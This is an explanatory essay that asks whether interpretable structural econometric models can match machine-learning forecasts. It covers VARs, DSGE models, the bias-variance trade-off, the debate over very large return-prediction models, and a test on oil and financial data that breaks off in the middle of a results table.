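# Can Interpretable Structural Econometric Models Match Black-Box Machine Learning Forecasts, and What Would It Mean If They Did?

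## Structural models, flexible learners and how forecasts are scored

Economic forecasting means using existing data to predict quantities such as inflation, output, unemployment or the price of oil. Economists use two broad kinds of model. In a structural model, the equations or the random shocks that disturb them have an economic meaning that rests on stated assumptions. One shock might be a fall in the supply of oil, and another a surprise rise in interest rates. A flexible learner is an algorithm, usually from machine learning, that fits a wide range of relationships between past data and later outcomes, whose form is not specified in advance. Many learners are black boxes, meaning they give no readable account of how they arrive at their predictions. Learners have won accuracy contests in many other fields, so economists who prefer structural models have a practical reason to ask whether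 requiring economic meaning makes forecasts less accurate.

Central banks have the most direct interest in the answer. Interest rates affect prices with a long delay, so a bank that sets rates has to act on a forecast. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, draws on Ben Bernanke's 2024 review of the Bank of England to explain that central bank forecasts both inform rate decisions and help to manage market expectations. Both uses require an explanation as well as a number. Inflation of 4% next year may warrant one response if it comes from strong demand and another if it comes from an energy shock that will fade. Brignone and Piffer (2026), in *Structural forecast analysis*, a Bank of England working paper, argue that the narrative of a forecast is no less important than the forecast itself. Finextra's *AI not ready for central bank policy making* reports a similar view from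 Robinson, an economist at Singapore's central bank, who quoted former Federal Reserve governor Laurence Meyer's advice that anyone who forecasts with a model should "start with a paradigm and end with a story".

Central banks already use both kinds of model. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, relies on data-driven models for the coming quarters and on a large structural model for the next three to four years, according to a speech by its governor, *Research-based models in monetary policy decision-making* (Bache, 2026). The European Central Bank has used a machine-learning model, a variant of the random forest with 60 variables, since the end of 2022. The model helps staff judge the risks around their inflation projections, according to *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026).

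### From the VAR to the DSGE model

Much economic forecasting starts from the vector autoregression, or VAR, in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables. Take inflation and output growth, measured every quarter. A VAR of the two might contain the equation

inflation this quarter = 0.5 + 0.6 × (inflation last quarter) + 0.1 × (growth last quarter) + error

and a second equation of the same form for growth. If last quarter's inflation was 3% and its growth 2%, the forecast is 0.5 + 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.5%. Regression on past data supplies the coefficients. For any number of variables, and for p past quarters, the general form is

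yₜ = c + Π₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Πₚyₜ₋ₚ + uₜ

Here yₜ is the list of variables, c is a list of constants, each Π is a table of coefficients, and uₜ is the list of errors. Another table, Σ, gives the typical size of the errors and how they move together. To forecast more than one quarter ahead, the forecaster sets future errors to zero and feeds each forecast back into the equations. With one lag and no constant, the forecast for h quarters ahead is Πʰyₜ.

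None of this has an economic meaning yet. An error in the inflation equation could come from strong demand, from dear energy or from a mixture. A structural VAR, or SVAR, adds one more equation,

uₜ = Bεₜ

in which εₜ is a list of independent shocks with names ("demand", "supply") and B gives the effect of each shock on each variable in the quarter when it hits. The data do not settle B. They settle Σ, and B has only to satisfy BB′ = Σ. With two variables Σ contains three distinct numbers and B contains four, so infinitely many versions of B fit the data equally well. The economist picks one by means of an identifying assumption, for instance that a surprise in interest rates leaves output unchanged within the quarter, and every impulse response computed afterwards depends on that choice.

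The forecast Πʰyₜ, however, does not contain B, so two economists who use the same VAR but disagree about B will publish the same forecast. As Brignone and Piffer explain, an ordinary forecast needs only the reduced form, meaning the VAR without B, and the structural form is needed only for a forecast that assumes particular economic shocks. B is useful once new data arrive and forecasters have to explain their errors. In one simulation by Brignone and Piffer, inflation comes in exactly as forecast, yet the next forecast has it falling below its average. The reduced form shows this change without explaining it, while the structural form explains it by a demand shock and a supply shock whose effects on inflation cancelled out at first, with the disinflationary effect of the supply shock still to come. The Bank of England's modelling toolkit includes an eight-variable SVAR, described by Brignone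 and Piffer (2025) in *A structural VAR model for the UK economy*, which gives policymakers this kind of explanation for forecast revisions.

An ordinary VAR or SVAR has one set of coefficients for the whole sample. A time-varying version, the TVP-SVAR, lets them drift:

yₜ = cₜ + Π₁,ₜyₜ₋₁ + … + Πₚ,ₜyₜ₋ₚ + Bₜεₜ

Primiceri (2004), in *Time Varying Structural Vector Autoregressions and Monetary Policy*, built a model of this type for the United States in which the coefficients and the size and co-movement of the errors all change over time. The usual assumption is that each coefficient equals its previous value plus a small random step, so a forecast starts from the latest estimates. The drawback is the number of parameters to estimate. Three variables with two lags already need 21 coefficients, and in a TVP-SVAR each one has its own path through time.

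A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model is built from descriptions of how households choose between spending and saving, how firms set prices and hire, and how the central bank sets interest rates. They all look ahead over time (dynamic), random shocks disturb their decisions (stochastic), and those decisions must be consistent with one another (general equilibrium). Once solved and simplified to linear equations, the model resembles an SVAR in that it links today's variables to the recent past and to named shocks. Unlike in an SVAR, a modest number of parameters, such as the share of firms that change their prices in a given quarter, governs all the coefficients. Norges Bank's DSGE model, NEMO, includes a petroleum sector to suit Norway's economy, and Bache says that staff use it both to work out which shocks have hit the economy and to forecast.

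### Structural, interpretable and accurate

"Structural" is a matter of degree. Christopher Sims, who introduced VARs to macroeconomics, gave a demanding definition in *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980): a structure is whatever stays fixed when policy changes. By that standard, the same equation can be structural for one purpose and useless for another. To predict the effect of taxing a good for the first time, an economist needs separate estimates of supply and demand. If the tax has existed for years and has varied for unrelated reasons, a regression of sales on the tax rate is enough. Even DSGE parameters may fail this test. *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, 2007) estimates a DSGE model on US data while allowing its parameters to drift, and finds strong evidence that they changed within the sample.

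*Structural Scenario Analysis with Svars* (Rubio-Ramírez, 2018) presents SVARs as a middle course between committing to every detail of a full structural model and leaving causes out altogether. The econometrician Adrian Pagan drew the range of models as a curve in his 2003 review for the Bank of England, with fit to theory on one axis and fit to data on the other. Mainly Macro's *Data, Theory and Central Bank Models* (2013) reads the curve as the best a bank can do with fixed resources, so that more of one means less of the other. But a model can also sit inside the curve, and Pagan judged in the Bank of England's *Report on modelling and forecasting at the BoE* that the Bank's own model did, so it could gain theoretical coherence with no loss of fit. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee accepted this in the *Bank's response to the Pagan report*.

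A structural model need not be interpretable, if interpretable means that a person can follow its workings. In *Central reservations*, Alan Taylor (2026), a member of the same committee, gave the example of the Bank's recent inflation forecasts. Viewed through COMPASS, the Bank's main DSGE model, they implied positive demand shocks throughout the forecast period. These shocks were a by-product of the interest-rate path the forecasters fed in and of their own judgement, and nobody had necessarily argued for them. Taylor called them "somewhat occluded", and the reasoning was hard to see even though every shock had an economic name.

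Interpretable models are not necessarily accurate either. The statistician Leo Breiman showed Colorado judges a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, that predicted delays in criminal trials. He overheard one judge say that the results for a certain district were no surprise. In *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001), he graded such trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. He gave random forests, which combine many trees, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. On a letter-recognition task, a single tree was wrong 12.4% of the time and a forest 3.4%.

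The two economists who disagree about B forecast equally well, but at most one of them is right about the economy, so accurate forecasts don't show that a model's structure is correct.

### How three learners make a forecast

Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes both traditions as searches for the prediction rule that best fits the data, but over different sets of rules. Economists start with a small set of rules that all have an economic interpretation, while machine learning researchers start with a very large set. The three learners that recur in economic forecasting search their large sets in different ways.

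Gaussian process regression works by resemblance. The user chooses a formula for how similar any two situations are, typically one in which similarity fades smoothly as the situations grow further apart, and the algorithm estimates from the data how fast it fades. The forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes:

forecast = k′(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

where y holds the past outcomes (measured from their average), k the similarity of today's conditions to each past month, K the similarity of the past months to one another and σ² the amount of noise (I is the identity matrix). Months that look like the present usually count for most. The method also yields a margin of error, which widens when nothing in the past resembles today; in that case the forecast drifts back towards the average.

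A neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, and the last layer produces the forecast. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the errors on past data. Without the middle layers and their nonlinear functions, the network is an ordinary linear regression. With a single middle layer and enough units in it, as Liang notes, it can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. The weights seldom have an economic interpretation.

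A random forest grows hundreds of decision trees, each on a random resampling of the data, and usually considers only a few randomly chosen variables at each split. A tree that forecasts inflation might first separate months with wage growth above 4% from the rest, then divide each group again by energy prices. Its forecast is the average inflation rate in the current month's group, and the forest's forecast is the average over all the trees, which is more stable than a single tree's. Because every tree averages past outcomes, a standard forest can never forecast inflation higher than the highest rate in its training data.

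### Scoring a forecast

A learner this flexible can reproduce its own data almost perfectly, including the noise, and then forecast badly. Statisticians call this overfitting, and they guard against it with out-of-sample tests, which score a model only on data not used to fit it. Settings such as the number of layers in a network must be chosen on a separate stretch of data, because choosing them on the test data would make the final score too favorable.

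Economic forecasts also have to be tested in time order, because a random split would let a model train on 2020 and "forecast" 2019. Suppose monthly data start in January 2000. With an expanding window, the forecaster fits the model on the 180 months to December 2014, forecasts January 2015, adds that month to the data, refits on 181 months, forecasts February, and so on. With a rolling window, the forecaster drops the oldest month whenever a new one is added, so the model is always fitted on 180 months. An expanding window gives more data, which helps a learner with many parameters. A rolling window discards history that may no longer apply, so even a VAR with fixed coefficients can follow a slowly changing economy. The choice of window can therefore change which model forecasts better. Neither scheme quite reproduces a forecaster's position at the time, because official figures are later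 revised. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, refit their models step by step this way but acknowledge that they make no allowance for those revisions.

The usual score is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. If a model misses inflation by 1, −1 and 5 percentage points in three years, the squared misses are 1, 1 and 25. Their average is 9, so the RMSE is the square root of 9, or 3 points. The average miss, ignoring signs, is only 2.33 points. Squaring makes one large miss count more than several small ones. This suits a central bank that fears large misses, but a single crisis in the test period can decide how the models rank.

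An RMSE of 3 is good or bad only in comparison with a benchmark. The simplest benchmark is the no-change forecast, which sets next month's value equal to this month's. It is hard to beat for oil, shares and currencies, because if traders could foresee a price rise they would buy now and the price would rise at once. For slower series such as inflation or unemployment, the standard benchmark is an autoregression, a VAR with a single variable, which typically forecasts a gradual return to the average. It has only a few coefficients to estimate, so it picks up little noise. Chi and colleagues recount that early experiments with neural networks, in the 1980s and 1990s, improved on linear benchmarks only to a limited extent. A structural model that matches a learner's RMSE has achieved little if both lose to the no-change forecast.

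Two models' RMSEs are almost never exactly equal, and statistical tests can gauge whether chance might explain the gap. But a test may find no significant difference simply because there was too little data. Saying that one model matches another should mean that their out-of-sample accuracy differs by no more than a margin the researcher stated in advance.

### Where the opposition came from

The dispute between the two traditions began within economics, before machine learning had much to do with it. In the 1970s forecasters used structural models with hundreds of equations, and the builders identified cause and effect mostly by leaving variables out of particular equations. For example, they might assume that the weather in Brazil affected the supply of coffee but not American demand for it. Sims called this identification "incredible". Americans who read of a frost in Brazil might well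 stock up on coffee before the price rose, so the weather belongs in the demand equation too. One well-known model, built by the Federal Reserve and MIT, treated over 90 variables as determined outside the economy it described. Some of these, like export volumes, were treated this way mainly because explaining them would have been too much work.

Sims argued that such models were useful despite their false assumptions, because a false restriction in a large model can reduce forecast errors by leaving less to estimate from the data. Sims (1982) described the restrictions as simplifications that might help a forecasting model but were not prior knowledge. His alternative, the VAR, drops them and lets every variable depend on the past values of all the others. The SVAR later put a few assumptions back.

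Breiman, a statistician, went further in his criticism. He divided his profession into two cultures, one that assumes a model of how nature produced the data and one that treats the process as unknown and judges an algorithm by its predictions. He estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first. He complained that their conclusions described the model rather than nature, and that the standard checks of fit rarely revealed the difference. His tests used data on letters, tumours and satellite images, often with thousands of separate examples. An economist may have only a few hundred months of data from one changing economy, so the advantage of random forests in his tests does not necessarily extend to economic forecasting.

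Breiman also observed that many different models can predict about equally well, which applies more directly to economics. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of 30, and many of the resulting equations are likely to have errors within 1% of the best while implying that different variables matter. In one experiment, he trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It is a problem for both learners and structural models, because good forecasts are not enough to choose one explanation among many that forecast equally well.

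Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, criticizes the assumption, common in many disciplines, that a model which explains well must also predict well. Explanatory modelling tests causal hypotheses drawn from theory, while predictive modelling aims at accurate values for new observations, and a model can do one well and the other poorly. Pereira (2025), in *Predictive economics*, discusses this distinction alongside Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that predictive accuracy should be the main test of a model's value. A structural model that forecasts less accurately than a random forest fails Friedman's test, but Shmueli's distinction leaves open whether it explains anything.

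## Theory: when imposing structure costs accuracy and when it helps

A model with false restrictions can still forecast better than one without them, as Sims observed of the large models of the 1970s. The reason lies in how forecast errors add up. Suppose next quarter's inflation is

y = f(x) + ε

where x is what the forecaster can observe today, f is the true relationship, and ε is noise with variance σ² that nothing in x could have predicted. The forecaster does not know f and estimates it from past data, which gives a forecast f̂. A different sample of history would have given a different f̂. If f̄ is the average over all such samples, the forecast error has three parts:

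y − f̂ = ε + (f − f̄) + (f̄ − f̂)

Squaring this and averaging removes the cross terms, because next quarter's noise is unrelated to past data and f̄ − f̂ averages zero. That leaves

expected squared error = σ² + (f − f̄)² + Var(f̂)

No model can remove the noise, σ². The squared bias, (f − f̄)², comes from a model of the wrong form, and more data will not reduce it. The estimation variance, Var(f̂), comes from the estimates' dependence on the particular sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

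In a linear regression, the estimation variance at input x is σ²x′(X′X)⁻¹x, where X holds the past inputs. With k coefficients and T observations, the average of x′(X′X)⁻¹x over the sample is exactly k/T. So each coefficient adds about σ²/T to the expected squared error, provided the new quarter resembles the old ones.

In a VAR with eight variables and four lags, each equation has 33 coefficients. Estimating them from 231 quarters of data (nearly 58 years) gives an estimation variance of 33/231, or 14.3% of the noise variance. If an economic theory fixes 20 of those coefficients in advance, estimation variance falls by 20/231, or 8.7% of the noise variance, and the restrictions improve the forecast as long as the squared bias they cause is smaller than that. If the noise has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the restrictions can bias forecasts by a typical 0.29 points before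 they stop helping. With ten times as much data, that limit drops to 0.09 points. Restrictions are therefore much more likely to help in quarterly macroeconomics than on the large datasets where machine learning had its best-known successes.

The same arithmetic applies to a single coefficient. Leaving it out improves the forecast if its true size is less than one standard error, so a forecaster can be right to ignore an effect that exists. Economists usually set a higher bar and want an estimate of about two standard errors before they call an effect significant. Shrinking the estimate toward zero is often better than either keeping it or dropping it. If the true size is exactly one standard error, estimating the coefficient freely and dropping it add the same expected squared error to the forecast, and cutting the estimate in half adds only half as much.

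Ridge regression applies this compromise to every coefficient at once by adding a penalty that pulls the estimates towards zero. The penalty is equivalent to a Bayesian prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which values are plausible. Chi and colleagues recount how this connection led economists to adopt Bayesian VARs with many variables. In their test on unemployment, this kind of shrinkage was essential and nonlinearity added little. Economic theory can replace zero with a target that has economic content, which helps to the extent that the new target is closer to the truth.

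### The limit set by noise

Noise also limits how much two forecasts can differ in accuracy. Suppose the best possible forecast of a series explains 5% of its variance. Its squared error is then 95% as large as that of a forecast that always predicts the average, so its RMSE is 2.5% lower (√0.95 ≈ 0.975). No model, structural or otherwise, can do better. If one model explains 3% of the variance and another 2%, their RMSEs differ by half a percent.

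Gaps of this size are very hard to detect. With normally distributed data, it takes about 310 independent forecasts, or 26 years of monthly ones, before the expected difference in squared error between the perfect and naive forecasts reaches two standard errors. Two real models differ by less, so telling them apart takes even longer. Ties are therefore normal for nearly unpredictable series and provide little information about the models. The margin that defines a match has to be small relative to the possible gain. With a 3% margin, the naive forecast here would count as a match for the perfect one. Where the best forecast explains half the variance, its RMSE is 29% below that of the naive forecast, which is a large enough gap for real differences between models to be visible.

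It is not always obvious whether a model already predicts as well as its inputs allow. Liang separates two reasons for a poor forecast. The model may miss a relationship between its inputs and the outcome, in which case a better equation will help, or the inputs may lack the necessary information, in which case further progress requires measuring something new. For example, if people value the same lottery differently when an experimenter words it differently, no model that uses only the odds and the prizes can predict their answers exactly.

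### Accuracy and interpretability without a trade-off

If many models predict about equally well, perhaps one of them is easy to understand. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued along these lines in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. She called the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data whose variables already have a meaning. In one of her examples, three rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula.

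The general argument uses the Rashomon set, which contains all the models whose error is within a small margin of the best. The name comes from an effect that Breiman described. When this set is large and varied, Rudin reasons, it probably includes an interpretable model. Economic samples produce large sets. With 231 quarters, moving one regression coefficient 1.5 standard errors from its best estimate, and letting the others adjust, raises the average squared error by only 1%. Suppose the estimated effect of wages on inflation is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2. With a 1% margin, the set then includes both a model with an effect of zero and one with an effect of 0.6.

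Breiman distrusted the explanation suggested by any one good model because many different models can predict well. Rudin expected at least one of those models to be readable for the same reason. Both can be right, because a set of good models that contains a simple one may well contain several that contradict each other. A readable model also need not be structural. The three rules for predicting rearrest, for example, do not show what would happen if a court changed its sentencing.

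The argument makes a simple, accurate model likely but doesn't guarantee one, and Rudin acknowledges that finding it can take a great deal of computation and expert effort. In forecasting, two models that were equally accurate over the past 20 years can also diverge in the next recession, so a forecaster who picks the interpretable one loses no accuracy on the old data but may lose some later.

Economists generally expect a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. Liang describes economic modelling as preserving interpretability but missing some regularities in the data. With unlimited data, an economist's model can at best match the most accurate rule in a large enough set, because that set includes the economist's rules. With 231 quarters, the error added by searching the larger set can exceed the gain.

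### Drifting coefficients as a Gaussian process

The two camps also share more mathematics than their vocabulary suggests. A regression with drifting coefficients, which is one equation of a TVP model, looks very different from Gaussian process regression, but it is a special case of it. Write the regression as

yₜ = xₜ′βₜ + εₜ,  βₜ = βₜ₋₁ + uₜ

where the starting coefficients β₀ are normally distributed around zero with covariance P, and each random step uₜ is normal with covariance Q. Adding up the steps gives βₜ = β₀ + u₁ + … + uₜ. The coefficients at two dates t and s have in common β₀ and all the steps up to the earlier date, so their covariance is P + min(t,s)Q. The model's prediction for input x at time t, before noise, is x′βₜ. Its covariance with the prediction for input z at time s is therefore

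k = x′(P + min(t,s)Q)z

Any collection of these predictions is jointly normal because the predictions are weighted sums of normal variables, so they form a Gaussian process. The function k, called the kernel, measures how similar two situations are. Putting it into the Gaussian process forecasting formula, k′(K + σ²I)⁻¹y, gives the same next-period forecast as the drifting regression.

If Q is zero, the coefficients never move, the kernel reduces to the linear kernel x′Pz, and the model is an ordinary Bayesian linear regression. If Q is positive, older observations count for less. For example, with one variable, P = 1 and Q = 0.01, the coefficient at month 100 has a correlation of 0.997 with the previous month's coefficient and 0.84 with the one from five years earlier.

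Researchers have reached this overlap from both sides. In econometrics, *Time-Varying Parameters as Ridge Regressions* (2020) rewrites the drifting regression as a ridge regression with one tuning parameter, which the forecaster can choose by cross-validation (testing candidate values on data held back from the fit). In engineering, *Distributed Time-Varying Gaussian Regression via Kalman Filtering* (2025) approximates a Gaussian process with a linear regression on transformed inputs and lets the coefficients follow a random walk. It estimates the coefficients with the Kalman filter, which updates them each time an observation arrives and is also the textbook method for drifting regressions in economics. *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses the same random walk to let a Gaussian process follow a changing function.

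A regression with drifting coefficients and a Gaussian process with the matching kernel give the same forecast one period ahead, given the error variances. In Primiceri's model those variances also drift, so the model is a Gaussian process only for a given path of the variances. Forecasts further ahead multiply uncertain coefficients by uncertain inputs, and the product is no longer normally distributed, so the equivalence fails.

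The kernel has no economic content because it depends on P and Q but, like an ordinary VAR forecast, not on B. The economic meaning of a TVP-SVAR comes from the identifying assumption behind B. An engineer who accepted that assumption could add it to the equivalent set of Gaussian processes.

The choice of kernel does matter for forecasts in unfamiliar conditions. Most applied work uses the radial basis function, or RBF, kernel:

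k = s² exp(−‖x − z‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here s² is the variance of the function before any data arrive, and ℓ sets how fast similarity fades with distance. At a distance of ℓ the similarity is 61% of its maximum, at 2ℓ it is 14%, and at 4ℓ it is 0.03%. At 4ℓ from everything in the sample, the forecast returns to its prior mean, usually the historical average. A linear kernel instead extends the fitted line. Suppose that, within the range of past data, a 10% rise in the oil price adds 0.2 points to inflation. For an unprecedented rise of 80%, the linear model adds 1.6 points, while an RBF model with a short ℓ adds almost nothing. Both results depend on assumptions about a region without data, and accurate forecasts in ordinary times give little help in choosing between them.

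### The dispute over very large models

The RBF kernel is central to an argument over whether forecasters should keep their models small. By the k/T rule, each added coefficient increases estimation variance. As the number of coefficients approaches the number of observations, the regression fits every past return exactly, including the noise, and its forecasts become highly unstable. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) studied models with more coefficients than observations. Infinitely many sets of coefficients then fit the data perfectly, and the usual method selects the set with the smallest values. Adding more coefficients enlarges the range of sets that fit, so the selected values get smaller and the forecasts stabilise again. Statisticians call this pattern double descent.

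A larger model can approximate the unknown f more closely. Kelly and colleagues proved that, with the best amount of ridge shrinkage and under certain conditions on how the predictors are correlated, the forecast's expected accuracy rises with every predictor added. So does the expected Sharpe ratio (the average return above the safe interest rate, divided by its volatility) of an investor who follows the forecast. In a later presentation, *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) says to "use the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of predictors.

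Kelly and colleagues tested the theorem on monthly US stock market returns from 1926 to 2020, using 15 standard predictors such as dividend yields, interest rates, inflation and last month's return. They generated up to 12,000 random Fourier features from the predictors, each the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of them. They fitted the model on only the previous 12 months, forecast the next month, and invested in proportion to the forecast. The largest models reached Sharpe ratios above 0.4, and their return after allowing for exposure to the market was 2.6 to 2.9 standard errors above zero. The strategy cut its holdings ahead of 14 of the 15 recessions in the sample. Most of the models had a negative out-of-sample R², meaning their squared errors were larger than the benchmark's. Kelly and colleagues respond that R² penalises forecasts of the wrong size even when their direction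 is right, and that an investor can profit from the direction.

The critics doubt that a model can learn anything about 15 slow-moving predictors from 12 months of data. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, showed that with thousands of random features, the regression is nearly identical to one that uses the RBF kernel. Its forecast is therefore a weighted sum of the last 12 returns, with more weight on months whose predictors resemble today's. Because predictors such as dividend yields and interest rates move slowly, those months are almost always the most recent ones. When the predictors are volatile, every past month looks less similar to today, so all the weights fall. The result is a momentum strategy that buys after the market has risen and takes smaller positions in turbulent times.

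Nagel then built that strategy directly, with weights that decline in a straight line over 12 months, divided by the variance of the predictors. Its return after adjusting for the market was 3.7 standard errors above zero, compared with 2.4 for the 12,000-feature model. Adjusting for the simple strategy as well removed about two thirds of the large model's excess return. In the most telling experiment, Nagel altered the returns so that gains tended to reverse, and the large model kept buying after gains and lost money. If it had learned about momentum from its training data, it should have stopped doing this once momentum was gone.

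*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a still simpler description of the model. Kelly and colleagues had left out the intercept, the constant term in the regression. With an intercept and the penalty that worked best in the original paper, the model's trading returns had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a strategy based on the average return of the past 12 months. Elmore and Strauss (2025) similarly found a correlation of 0.975 between the heavily penalised forecasts and the 12-month average.

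Guo and colleagues explain that double descent appears even when no predictor has any effect. The bias is then zero, and in the simplest case the estimation variance is σ²/(γ − 1), where γ is the number of coefficients per observation. This variance equals the noise variance, σ², at γ = 2 and is about a thousandth of it at γ = 1,000, as with 12,000 features and 12 months. The error falls as the model grows because the forecast converges on the average. In Guo and colleagues' tests, cross-validation selected the heaviest penalty available in 48% of months. The typical model then had 2.5 effective degrees of freedom, a count of parameters in which a coefficient shrunk by half counts as half a parameter. By that measure, a model with 12,000 coefficients is simpler than most textbook regressions, so a one-line rule unsurprisingly matches it. The rule also stopped working well after 1975, when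 its Sharpe ratio was 0.35, against 0.56 for holding the market.

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, replied that the challenges have "little bearing" on the original theory or evidence. Several of their specific answers appear in the critics' own papers and in lecture slides from Seoul National University, *Virtue of Complexity* (2025):

| Criticism | Reply by Kelly and Malamud | What the critics answer |
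|---|---|---|
| With an intercept, the model tracks the recent average return. | Leaving it out keeps the model from simply learning momentum, and the average monthly return is close to zero anyway (0.007). | The scaled returns in the regression average 0.16, five standard errors from zero (Guo and colleagues). |
| A simple momentum rule explains the profits. | Nagel's rule is a summary of their results, made after the fact. | The plain historical average, a long-standing benchmark, explains them equally well (Guo and colleagues). |
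| The gain from complexity disappears if forecasts from different random draws are averaged before scoring (Buncic). | An average of many small models is itself a complex model. | With very large models the order of averaging hardly matters, and the result is still momentum (Nagel). |

The reply about averaging is fair, and it suggests that the number of coefficients in any single model is a poor measure of complexity. The other two replies are weaker. Whether Nagel's rule came before or after the result does not affect the experiment with reversed returns, where only the kernel explanation accounts for the losses. None of this refutes the theorem, which concerns the case where a signal exists and the amount of shrinkage is right. But the 12-month test does not show a large model finding such a signal.

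The latest argument from Kelly's side concerns the noise limit itself. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, point out that a low score can mean that the data contain no signal, or that the model has too much estimation variance to find it. They calculate a quantity L, the least estimation error that a given method must make, as a share of the noise variance. For an ordinary regression L is about k/T. The share of variance that a perfect forecast would explain is then at least

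(R² + L) / (1 + L)

where R² is the model's out-of-sample score. If L is 0.25 and there is nothing to find, the model should score about −0.25. A score of zero means that it found enough signal to offset its own estimation error, and the formula puts true predictability at 20% or more.

Chen and colleagues get a bound of at least 20% for US market returns, although the best monthly models explain only 1 to 2%. The calculation assumes that the noise is independent and equally variable in every month, a strong assumption for stock returns, which have long calm spells and sudden crashes. For several series with a high bound, though, more complex models did find a signal out of sample. For example, the bound was 10% for the part of the Treasury bill rate that its own past does not predict, and a nonlinear model with a selected set of variables explained 10%. If the figure for market returns is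 also right, a structural model and a machine learning model that tied at 1 or 2% would both miss most of the predictable variation. Chen and colleagues suggest that structural approaches might be among those able to recover it.

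## A direct test on oil and financial data, 1999 to 2025

In theory, a structural model can forecast as well as a flexible learner on a few hundred months of data, but whether any actual model does has to be tested. Pokou, Sadefo Kamdem and Gnandi (2026) tested this directly in *Predictive Accuracy versus Interpretability in Energy Markets* and concluded that the two kinds of model forecast equally well. They used seven monthly series from January 1999 to July 2025. Their main interest was the price of Brent crude oil. The other six series were the yield on 10-year US government bonds, US consumer sentiment, an index of global economic policy uncertainty, US industrial production, the dollar–euro exchange rate and the average US price of electricity. They estimated their models on data up to February 2023 and tested the forecasts on the remaining 29 months.

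All the series are measured as monthly changes in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes. An RMSE of 0.05 therefore means a typical forecast error of about 5%. For the bond yield, that is 5% of the yield itself, or 0.2 percentage points when the yield is 4%.

### Two ways to extend a linear model

Every model in the test builds on one of two linear models, a VAR with one lag or a TVP-SVAR. Since identifying assumptions do not affect an ordinary forecast, any advantage of the TVP-SVAR over the VAR comes from its drifting coefficients. Pokou and colleagues extended each linear model with either a description of how its errors behave or a machine learning model trained to predict them.

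The descriptions begin with GARCH, a standard model of volatility that economists use because large surprises tend to cluster in time. It sets the variance of this month's error, hₜ, from last month's squared error and last month's variance:

hₜ = ω + αu²ₜ₋₁ + βhₜ₋₁

The sum α + β gives the share of a rise in variance that lasts from one month to the next. In the VAR's errors, the estimates of α and β for the bond yield are 0.039 and 0.960, so a rise in variance hardly fades. For Brent they are 0.348 and 0.087, so less than a tenth of the rise remains after three months. An extension called DCC lets the correlations between series vary over time in a similar way, and a version called ADCC lets them rise more after bad news than after good.

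A copula describes how several variables move together, separately from how each behaves on its own. To build one, a statistician replaces each error with its rank within its own series and then models the ranks jointly. In a Clayton copula, very low values tend to occur together, as when several markets crash at once. A Gumbel copula does the same for very high values, and a Frank copula treats highs and lows alike. Pokou and colleagues estimated a mixture of the three for each model. The weights were 71% Clayton, 29% Frank and 0% Gumbel for the TVP-SVAR, and 100% Clayton for the plain VAR.

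The learners work on the same errors. Pokou and colleagues tried Gaussian process regression, a neural network, a random forest and support vector regression, which fits a curve while ignoring misses smaller than a set tolerance. Each learner predicts the linear model's next error from its past errors, and the final forecast is the sum:

forecast = linear model's forecast + learner's forecast of its error

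If the errors contain no pattern, a good learner predicts zero for them and the hybrid gives the same forecast as the linear model. The study therefore compares two ways of extending the same linear model and does not include a stand-alone black box. The hybrid built on the TVP-SVAR still has that model's impulse responses.

### The results and the claim of parity

The full comparison covers 18 models. These are the out-of-sample RMSEs for the main ones:

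| Series | VAR | VAR + copula | VAR + Gaussian process | TVP-SVAR | TVP-SVAR + copula | TVP-SVAR + Gaussian process | TVP-SVAR + neural network | TVP-SVAR + random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond yield | 0.0501 | 0.0382 | 0.0358 | 0.0456 | 0.0372 | 0.0337 | 0.0368 | 0.0355 |
| Sentiment | 0.0710 | 0.0583 | 0.0567 | 0.0691 | 0.0572 | 0.0525 | 0.0580 | 0.0588 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1914 | 0.1803 | 0.1702 | 0.1896 | 0.1781 | 0.1580 | 0.1800 | 0.1788 |
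| Industrial production | 0.0056 | 0.0042 | 0.0041 | 0.0059 | 0.0043 | 0.0036 | 0.0045 | 0.0043 |
| Dollar–euro | 0.0151 | 0.0113 | 0.0101 | 0.0139 | 0.0104 | 0.0099 | 0.0109 | 0.0100 |
| Electricity | 0.0132 | 0.0102 | 0.0095 | 0.0120 | 0.0096 | 0.0089 | 0.0098 | 0.0095 |
| Brent | 0.0651 | 0.0471 | 0.0408 | 0.0502 | 0.0465 | 0.0403 | 0.0447 | 0.0434 |

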